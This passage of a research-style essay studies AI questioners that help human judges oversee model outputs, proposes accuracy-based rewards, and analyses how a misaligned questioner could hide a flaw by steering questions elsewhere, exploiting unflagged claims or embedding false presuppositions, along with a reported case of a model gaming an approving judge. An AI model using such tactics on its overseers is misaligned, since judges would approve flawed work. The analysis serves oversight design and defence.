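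The ratings also give a question no points for effort if its answer is a direct quotation from the paper, but an overseer may find such a question useful. For example, "Which units do the weight and the prescribed rate use?" is a poor question by that standard, yet it exposes a double dose in seconds. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone judged a paper more accurately after reading the questions.

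### A reward based on the judge's accuracy

A more direct approach would be to reward the questioner for what its questions do to the judge. No published work appears to have trained a questioner for overseers this way, so what follows is a proposal. The reward would be:

reward = judges' accuracy with the questions − judges' accuracy without them

The trainers would need outputs that experts have confirmed are sound, and would plant flaws in some of them. The questioner would write questions without knowing which outputs had flaws. One group of judges would review the outputs with the questions, and a similar group would review them for the same amount of time without the questions.

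Take 50 flawed outputs and 50 sound ones, with these invented results for two questioners:

| | Flaws caught (of 50) | Sound outputs accepted (of 50) | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 20 | 45 | 65% | |
| Specific questions | 32 | 44 | 76% | +11 points |
| Questions that only spread doubt | 35 | 28 | 63% | −2 points |

The doubtful questioner might ask "Are you sure nothing is missing here?" about every output. Judges then reject more flawed outputs, but also many more sound ones. If the trainers used only flawed outputs, this questioner would earn 30 points and the specific questioner 24, so training would favour vague suspicion. With sound outputs included, the specific questioner scores well above the doubtful one.

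The proportion of flawed outputs matters too. If only 5 outputs in 100 were flawed and the judges behaved the same way, accuracy would be 87.5% without questions and 86.8% with the specific ones. The better questioner would be penalized slightly, because the false alarms it causes would slightly outnumber the misses it prevents. Trainers could avoid this by using equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs, or by counting misses more heavily. If a miss counted ten times as much as a false alarm, the specific questions would again do much better than no questions, and the doubtful ones would still do harm overall.

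Work on training critics supports including correct outputs as well as flawed ones. *ReCrit* (2026) assigns a reward based on how an answer to a scientific problem changes after a critique. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for making a right answer wrong, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, and −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected. *Critique-RL* (2025) similarly found that a critic needs to be rewarded for telling right answers from wrong ones as well as for being helpful.

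The closest precedent for the proposed reward is *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), which rewards a tutor model when a simulated student can solve the problem after their conversation. The researchers expect that this reward alone would lead the tutor to give away many answers, so they also reward good teaching. A questioner might likewise learn to phrase critiques as questions. This matters for an overseer only if the questioner is sometimes wrong. In that case the sound outputs would partly correct this habit, because a leading question about a correct step would cause false alarms and lower the questioner's reward.

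### Why not reward questions that judges like?

Judges' ratings would be much easier to collect than measurements of accuracy. But a questioner trained on ratings could learn to ask the wrong kind of question, such as the what-if questions that people preferred in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

Training on approval can also produce answers that only seem right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), small models were rewarded when a larger model accepted their answers to maths problems. One small model added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the larger model accepted the answer. That small model's accuracy on test problems didn't improve when it was rewarded for approval, but rose by about 5 points when the reward depended on the correct answer. A model trained to ask questions could similarly learn to make judges feel thorough without helping them judge better.

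The main obstacle to the accuracy reward is the number of human judgments it requires. Even to detect a difference as large as the one between 65% and 76% with 80% probability takes about 270 judgments with the questions and 270 without, and training involves many such comparisons. A weaker model would have to replace the human judge during most of the training, with people checking the results from time to time. That model might easily answer questions that people can't, so the questioner could learn to ask questions that suit only the model.

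### What planted flaws can and can't measure

If editors plant flaws in some outputs and leave the sound ones untouched, a questioner could learn to spot the change in style and ask about that sentence, without learning to find errors. To reduce this risk, trainers could also make harmless edits to the sound outputs and include real mistakes that experts have confirmed. A questioner with bad aims might also recognise planted flaws as a test.

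The size of a flaw also affects the result. In the teaching-video study by Dong and colleagues, the planted errors were false scores from an AI, and experts caught 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The narration in one video also contained a real error that took outside knowledge to spot, placing DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI noticed the error, but all twelve experts initially accepted the explanation.

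The same study shows why researchers should record people's verdicts as well as whether they notice a problem. The experts first rated each video alone and could change their ratings after seeing the AI's scores. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones, so they could often tell the difference. Yet they changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted score and 17% of cases with a sound one.

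Experts given a false score were often right to leave their rating alone, since it may already have been correct. But an overseer who notices a flaw and approves the output anyway has let the flaw through, and a questioner rewarded for getting overseers to notice problems would still receive the full reward. The judges in a training experiment should therefore decide whether to accept each output, as well as say what they think is wrong with it.

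## Could a misaligned questioner steer the judge away from the real flaw?

A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Suppose the questioner is misaligned and wants the judge to accept the 22 ml dose, perhaps because the same model worked out the dose and has learned to seek approval for its answers. It can mislead the judge without lying by asking, "Does step 4 divide by the strength of the syrup?" The judge checks, sees that it does, and has less time left for step 3.

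Since the judge's time is limited, whoever picks the questions largely picks what the judge checks. A misaligned questioner can steer the judge away from the real flaw by asking about something else, without saying anything false. A critic with the same aim has a harder job. If it invents a flaw in step 4, the judge can refute the claim and the developer can penalise the critic in training. If it falsely reports that the calculation is sound, anyone who later notices the pounds can hold that against it. A critic could still distract the judge with a real but trivial flaw, so the problem isn't unique to questions.

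The question about step 4 even does well on the four tests for a good question. The verdict depends partly on step 4, the judge can answer the question, the answer would change if step 4 were wrong, and the wording doesn't hint at the answer. Someone rating questions one at a time would have no reason to mark it down. An honest questioner that hadn't noticed the units might have asked the same thing, so a single bad set of questions proves nothing about the questioner's aims.

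### Ten claims and time to check three

Suppose an output makes ten claims, one of them false, and the judge has time to check three. The judge always recognises the false claim on checking it. An honest questioner asks about three claims, and these include the false one 80% of the time. An *adverse* questioner, one that wants the flawed output to pass, knows which claim is false and never asks about it. The judge's chances of finding the flaw are:

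| What the judge checks | Honest questioner | Adverse questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Three claims at random | 30% | 30% |
| The three claims in the questions | 80% | 0% |
| Three of the seven claims left out | 9% | 43% |

If q is the chance that the questioner is working against the judge, a judge who follows its questions finds the flaw with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). That is better than random checking as long as q is below 62.5%. This margin looks comfortable, because few people would knowingly use a questioner that was more likely than not to be working against them.

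If there is a 10% chance that the questioner is adverse, an overseer who follows its questions finds the flaw 72% of the time on average. But if one model questions every output, its aims are probably the same each time. The overseer then has a 90% chance of finding most of the flaws and a 10% chance of finding none, however many outputs the model reviews. An overseer might reasonably accept a lower average to avoid the risk of missing every flaw.

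A misaligned questioner also makes the judge too confident. Suppose half of all outputs contain a false claim, and the judge checks three claims and finds nothing wrong. If the questioner is honest, the chance that the output is flawed falls from 50% to about 17%. If the questioner steers the judge away from the false claim, the chance stays at 50%, but a judge who trusts the questions will still believe it has fallen to about 17%.

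A judge who knows that the questioner is working against them can do better than random checking. If the questioner always avoids the flaw, the three claims it asks about must be true, and checking three of the other seven finds the flaw 43% of the time. But a questioner that expects this can sometimes ask about the flaw. If it does so 30% of the time, every claim is equally likely to be the false one, and the judge's chance of finding it falls to 30%, the same as with random checking. The questioner can't reduce the chance further for a judge who distrusts it, because the judge can always ignore the questions and pick claims at random.

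### A seller who points to the best features

Economists have studied similar problems in persuasion. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them.

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) applies this idea to a seller who always wants the sale and a buyer who can inspect one feature of the product. In the paper's numerical example, the product has four features, each good or bad. The number of good features is equally likely to be anything from zero to four, and the product is worth one unit of money per good feature. Suppose the price is 1.5 units.

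Without advice, the buyer inspects a random feature and buys if it is good, so a sale happens 50% of the time. If the seller names the best feature and the buyer inspects it, the model's formulas give an 80% chance of a sale. The seller gains this increase from a remark that costs the seller nothing, even though the buyer knows why the seller made it.

On average, this leaves the buyer slightly better off, gaining 0.80 units per product offered instead of 0.75. The buyer now buys all the products with one good feature, instead of a quarter of them, and these are a bad deal at 1.5 units. But the buyer also buys every product with two or three good features, which are good deals, and would otherwise have missed some of them. The buyer's advantage disappears at higher prices, but Ball and Gao show that in equilibrium the buyer never does worse than by inspecting a feature at random. Similar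 equilibria exist when the buyer can inspect several features.

That guarantee depends on the buyer knowing what the seller wants. An overseer who mistakes an adverse questioner for an honest one can do much worse than random checking (0% in the table).

Even learning an adviser's motives doesn't always help. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) studies a seller who discloses information to steer buyers towards more profitable items. If a rule makes the profits public, the seller can no longer steer buyers and may stop disclosing anything. Similarly, a questioner with a hidden aim might ask many useful questions to keep the judge's trust, then stop asking them once the judge learns of that aim.

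### Who should choose what to check?

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a version of Glazer and Rubinstein's problem on human participants. A *sender* received a hand of two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and told a *receiver* what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned money whenever the receiver accepted, while receivers earned it only for accepting good hands and rejecting bad ones.

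Receivers were right 52% of the time when they saw neither card, 78% when they chose which card to see, and 77% when the sender chose. In games where a total of 9 was enough for a good hand, they were right 87% of the time when they chose and 83% when the sender chose. Neither difference between receiver and sender choice was significant, but the experiment had too few independent groups of players to rule out a small advantage for receivers who chose.

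This roughly agrees with theory. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) considers a speaker who chooses what evidence to present. The listener can do as well, at best, as when the listener chooses what to check, because a listener who expects to see the speaker's strongest evidence can set a higher standard. In the card game, senders with two different cards showed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers should therefore have rejected any hand when the card shown was a 6 or lower. They usually did, but they still accepted more than 40% of hands when the card was a 6.

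An earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton's *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020), shows which bad hands the receivers accepted in the games with a threshold of 11:

| Type of bad hand | Accepted when the sender chose the card | Accepted when the receiver chose |
|---|---|---|
| One card of 7 or higher | 68% | 44% |
| Both cards below 7 | 14% | 23% |

Letting the sender choose made receivers worse at rejecting bad hands with a strong card and better at rejecting bad hands without one. These effects nearly cancelled out across all hands. They may not cancel out in oversight, because a misaligned questioner will nearly always have something sound to show the judge. For example, an output with nine true claims and one false one resembles a bad hand with a strong card.

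The players also had advantages that an overseer may lack. They knew that the sender wanted them to accept, and they saw both cards after each of the 30 rounds. An overseer may never find out that an accepted output was wrong.

### What silence means

A judge might hope to learn something from what the questioner leaves out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost. A wary buyer would wonder which charts he did not bring.

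In some markets, a seller cannot hide information by staying silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises Milgrom's argument, known as *unravelling*. The firm with the best news discloses it. Investors conclude that any silent firm has worse news, so the firm with the second-best news also discloses. The same reasoning applies to each remaining firm in turn, until all have disclosed.

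Unravelling requires investors to know that a silent firm has news and could prove it. If some firms have no news, a firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them. An adverse questioner can hide in the same way, because a judge can't tell whether it noticed the flaw. Even an honest questioner has to skip seven of the ten claims, because it can ask only three questions. In the example, each skipped claim has about a 3% chance of being the false one if the questioner is honest, and 14% if it is adverse. Silence about a claim is therefore a reason for suspicion only if the judge already doubts the questioner.

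People tend to err in the other direction. Burdea and colleagues report that in experiments on disclosure, people aren't sceptical enough about what others don't tell them. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes an experiment on this subject.

The implied truth effect is worse still, because people assume that whatever isn't flagged is fine. It also came up in the interviews about Iffy-Or-Not. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that warnings on some fake headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. In an early version of the research, described in Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*, 5,271 people rated 12 true and 12 false headlines.

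A misaligned questioner could exploit this by asking sharp questions about every step of the dose calculation except step 3. The effect may be weaker than with headlines, since a question, unlike a warning, doesn't give a verdict. The interface could counter it by labelling every unchecked claim "not checked". This would at least remind the judge that the absence of a question isn't approval, though a hurried judge might overlook seven labelled claims as easily as seven unlabelled ones.

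### Claims hidden inside questions

A misaligned questioner can also slip a false claim into a question, such as "Now that step 3 has converted the weight, does step 4 divide by the right strength?" While answering the question about step 4, the judge may assume that step 3 did convert the weight.

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested how leading questions affect memory in four experiments with 490 people. In one, people watched a film of a car accident, and some were then asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road. The film had no barn, but a week later, more than 17% of the people who had been asked that question said they had seen one. In general, people were more likely to report having seen an object if an earlier question had implied that it existed.

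Unlike Loftus's participants, who couldn't watch the film again, a judge can reread step 3. But the danger is greater when checking takes more effort. For example, a question that begins "Since the second experiment controlled for age..." may refer to a table 40 pages away when the judge has only a few minutes.

Hiding a false claim in a question is easier to police than directing the judge elsewhere, because the claim can be checked. A developer could require the questioner to list separately everything that each question takes for granted. For the question about step 4, the list would include "Step 3 converts the weight to kilograms". A judge or another program can check that claim, and the developer can penalise the questioner for making it. The questioner might leave the claim off its list, but someone who compares the list with the question can catch that too. These checks don't help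 with the plain question about step 4, which assumes nothing false.

### How persuasive is an AI that deceives?

The best experimental evidence about an AI helper with bad aims concerns explanations. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI told them whether the headline was true, and they could change their answer. Some of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. In half of the design, the AI also explained its verdicts.

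A wrong verdict from the AI by itself raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.7. The AI was better at discrediting true headlines than at promoting false ones. If that carries over to oversight, a helper with bad aims could also do harm by getting the judge to reject sound work.

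Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The result doesn't necessarily mean the deceptive explanations were better written, because someone who already leans towards the truth has little reason to change their rating when an honest AI agrees.

People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers weren't significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. But people believed a false headline less, by about 0.35 points, when the AI's explanation wouldn't have supported its verdict even if the explanation were true.

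That last result offers little protection against a misaligned questioner. A reader can notice that a reason doesn't support a conclusion, but a question about step 4 contains no reason or conclusion to check. However, the AI in this experiment did harm by asserting things, which a questioner mostly can't do.

The experiment therefore shows that a deceptive AI can mislead people, but not how well it could do so with questions. The studies of AI-written questions on logical arguments, meals, flawed plans and legal or medical problems all used questioners that were meant to help, so they can't show how judges would cope with one trying to hide a flaw. The case for the safeguards below rests on incentives and arithmetic, and each one still needs a test against a questioner that tries to mislead the judge.

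### Rival questioners

An overseer could use two questioners and reward each for asking about a flaw that the other left out. A questioner that hides a flaw then loses its reward whenever the other finds it.

In the ten-claim example, suppose an honest questioner and an adverse one together ask about six different claims. A judge who can't tell which questioner is which, and checks three of the six at random, finds the flaw 40% of the time. That is better than the 30% from random checking, but half the 80% the judge would reach with the honest questioner alone.

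The arrangement fails if both questioners want to hide the same flaw, which is likely if they are copies of one model. Competition may also make the judge less careful. Burdea and colleagues describe an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which people were less sceptical when they could choose among several competing senders than when they faced only one, possibly because having a choice gave them an illusion of control.

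### The judge's own checks first

A judge could also choose some checks independently of the questions. Suppose the judge picks one of the ten claims at random and checks it before seeing the questions, then uses the other two checks on claims the questioner asks about. This finds the flaw about 63% of the time with an honest questioner and 10% of the time with an adverse one, compared with 80% and 0% for a judge who only follows the questions.

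That is a lot of effort for a small gain on any one output. Random checks are more useful as a test of the questioner. An honest questioner leaves out one flaw in five, while an adverse one leaves out all of them. If random checks turn up five flaws and the questioner asked about none of them, it is either adverse or very unlucky, since an honest questioner would miss all five only about once in 3,000 times. Even if it is incompetent rather than adverse, the overseer has learned not to rely on it.

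Finding five flaws this way takes about 50 flawed outputs, however, because each random check has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw. A questioner that hides flaws in only a few important outputs might never produce enough evidence. The checks also have to be random, because a judge who chooses what to check by hunch can miss flaws that look fine.

### A required list of points

If the problem is that the questioner chooses what to ask about, the overseer can limit that choice by giving it a list of topics it must cover. For a dose calculation, the list might be the patient's weight, the units, the prescribed rate, the strength of the medicine and the arithmetic. The questioner then can't avoid asking about the units.

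A list of required points also makes it easier to interpret what the questioner leaves out. A questioner with time for only three questions would normally skip seven of ten claims, but skipping a required point visibly breaks the rules.

The questioner can still satisfy the list with a useless question, such as "Does the problem give the child's weight in a unit?" The judge may answer yes, tick off the units and move on. The overseer could also write the questions in advance, but that would leave the questioner little to contribute. Somebody also has to know what belongs on the list, which is much easier for a dose calculation than for a new kind of research. And a judge who has time to check only three points still can't check all ten on a list.

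### Scoring on planted flaws

An overseer who plants flaws knows what the questions should expose, and can score the questioner on what it leaves out as well as on what it asks. A questioner that avoids every flaw would quickly fail, unless it recognised the planted ones as a test. Even a misaligned questioner has to ask useful questions most of the time to keep a good score.

A misaligned questioner can still be selective. Suppose it asks about 80% of the flaws of most kinds but never about one kind, which makes up a tenth of the total. On a test with 20 planted flaws in the same proportions, it would ask about 14 on average, compared with 16 for an honest questioner. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The overseer could plant many more flaws and score each kind separately, but this works only for the kinds the overseer thinks to plant.

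### A different model as questioner

A model that asks questions about its own output may have an incentive to steer the judge away from flaws in it. Using a model from another developer as the questioner reduces that incentive. This safeguard is easy to add, since the overseer only has to send the output to a second system.

The second model may be less capable but still be the better choice. In the ten-claim example, suppose it is certain to be honest but asks about the flaw only 50% of the time. The judge should still prefer it if the more capable questioner has more than a 37.5% chance of being adverse.

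Nobody can be certain that the second model is honest. Its developer may have trained it on similar data and with similar rewards for approval as the first model, so it could have the same blind spots or even the same aims. An overseer who wrongly treats the two models as independent will be too confident in whatever passes both.
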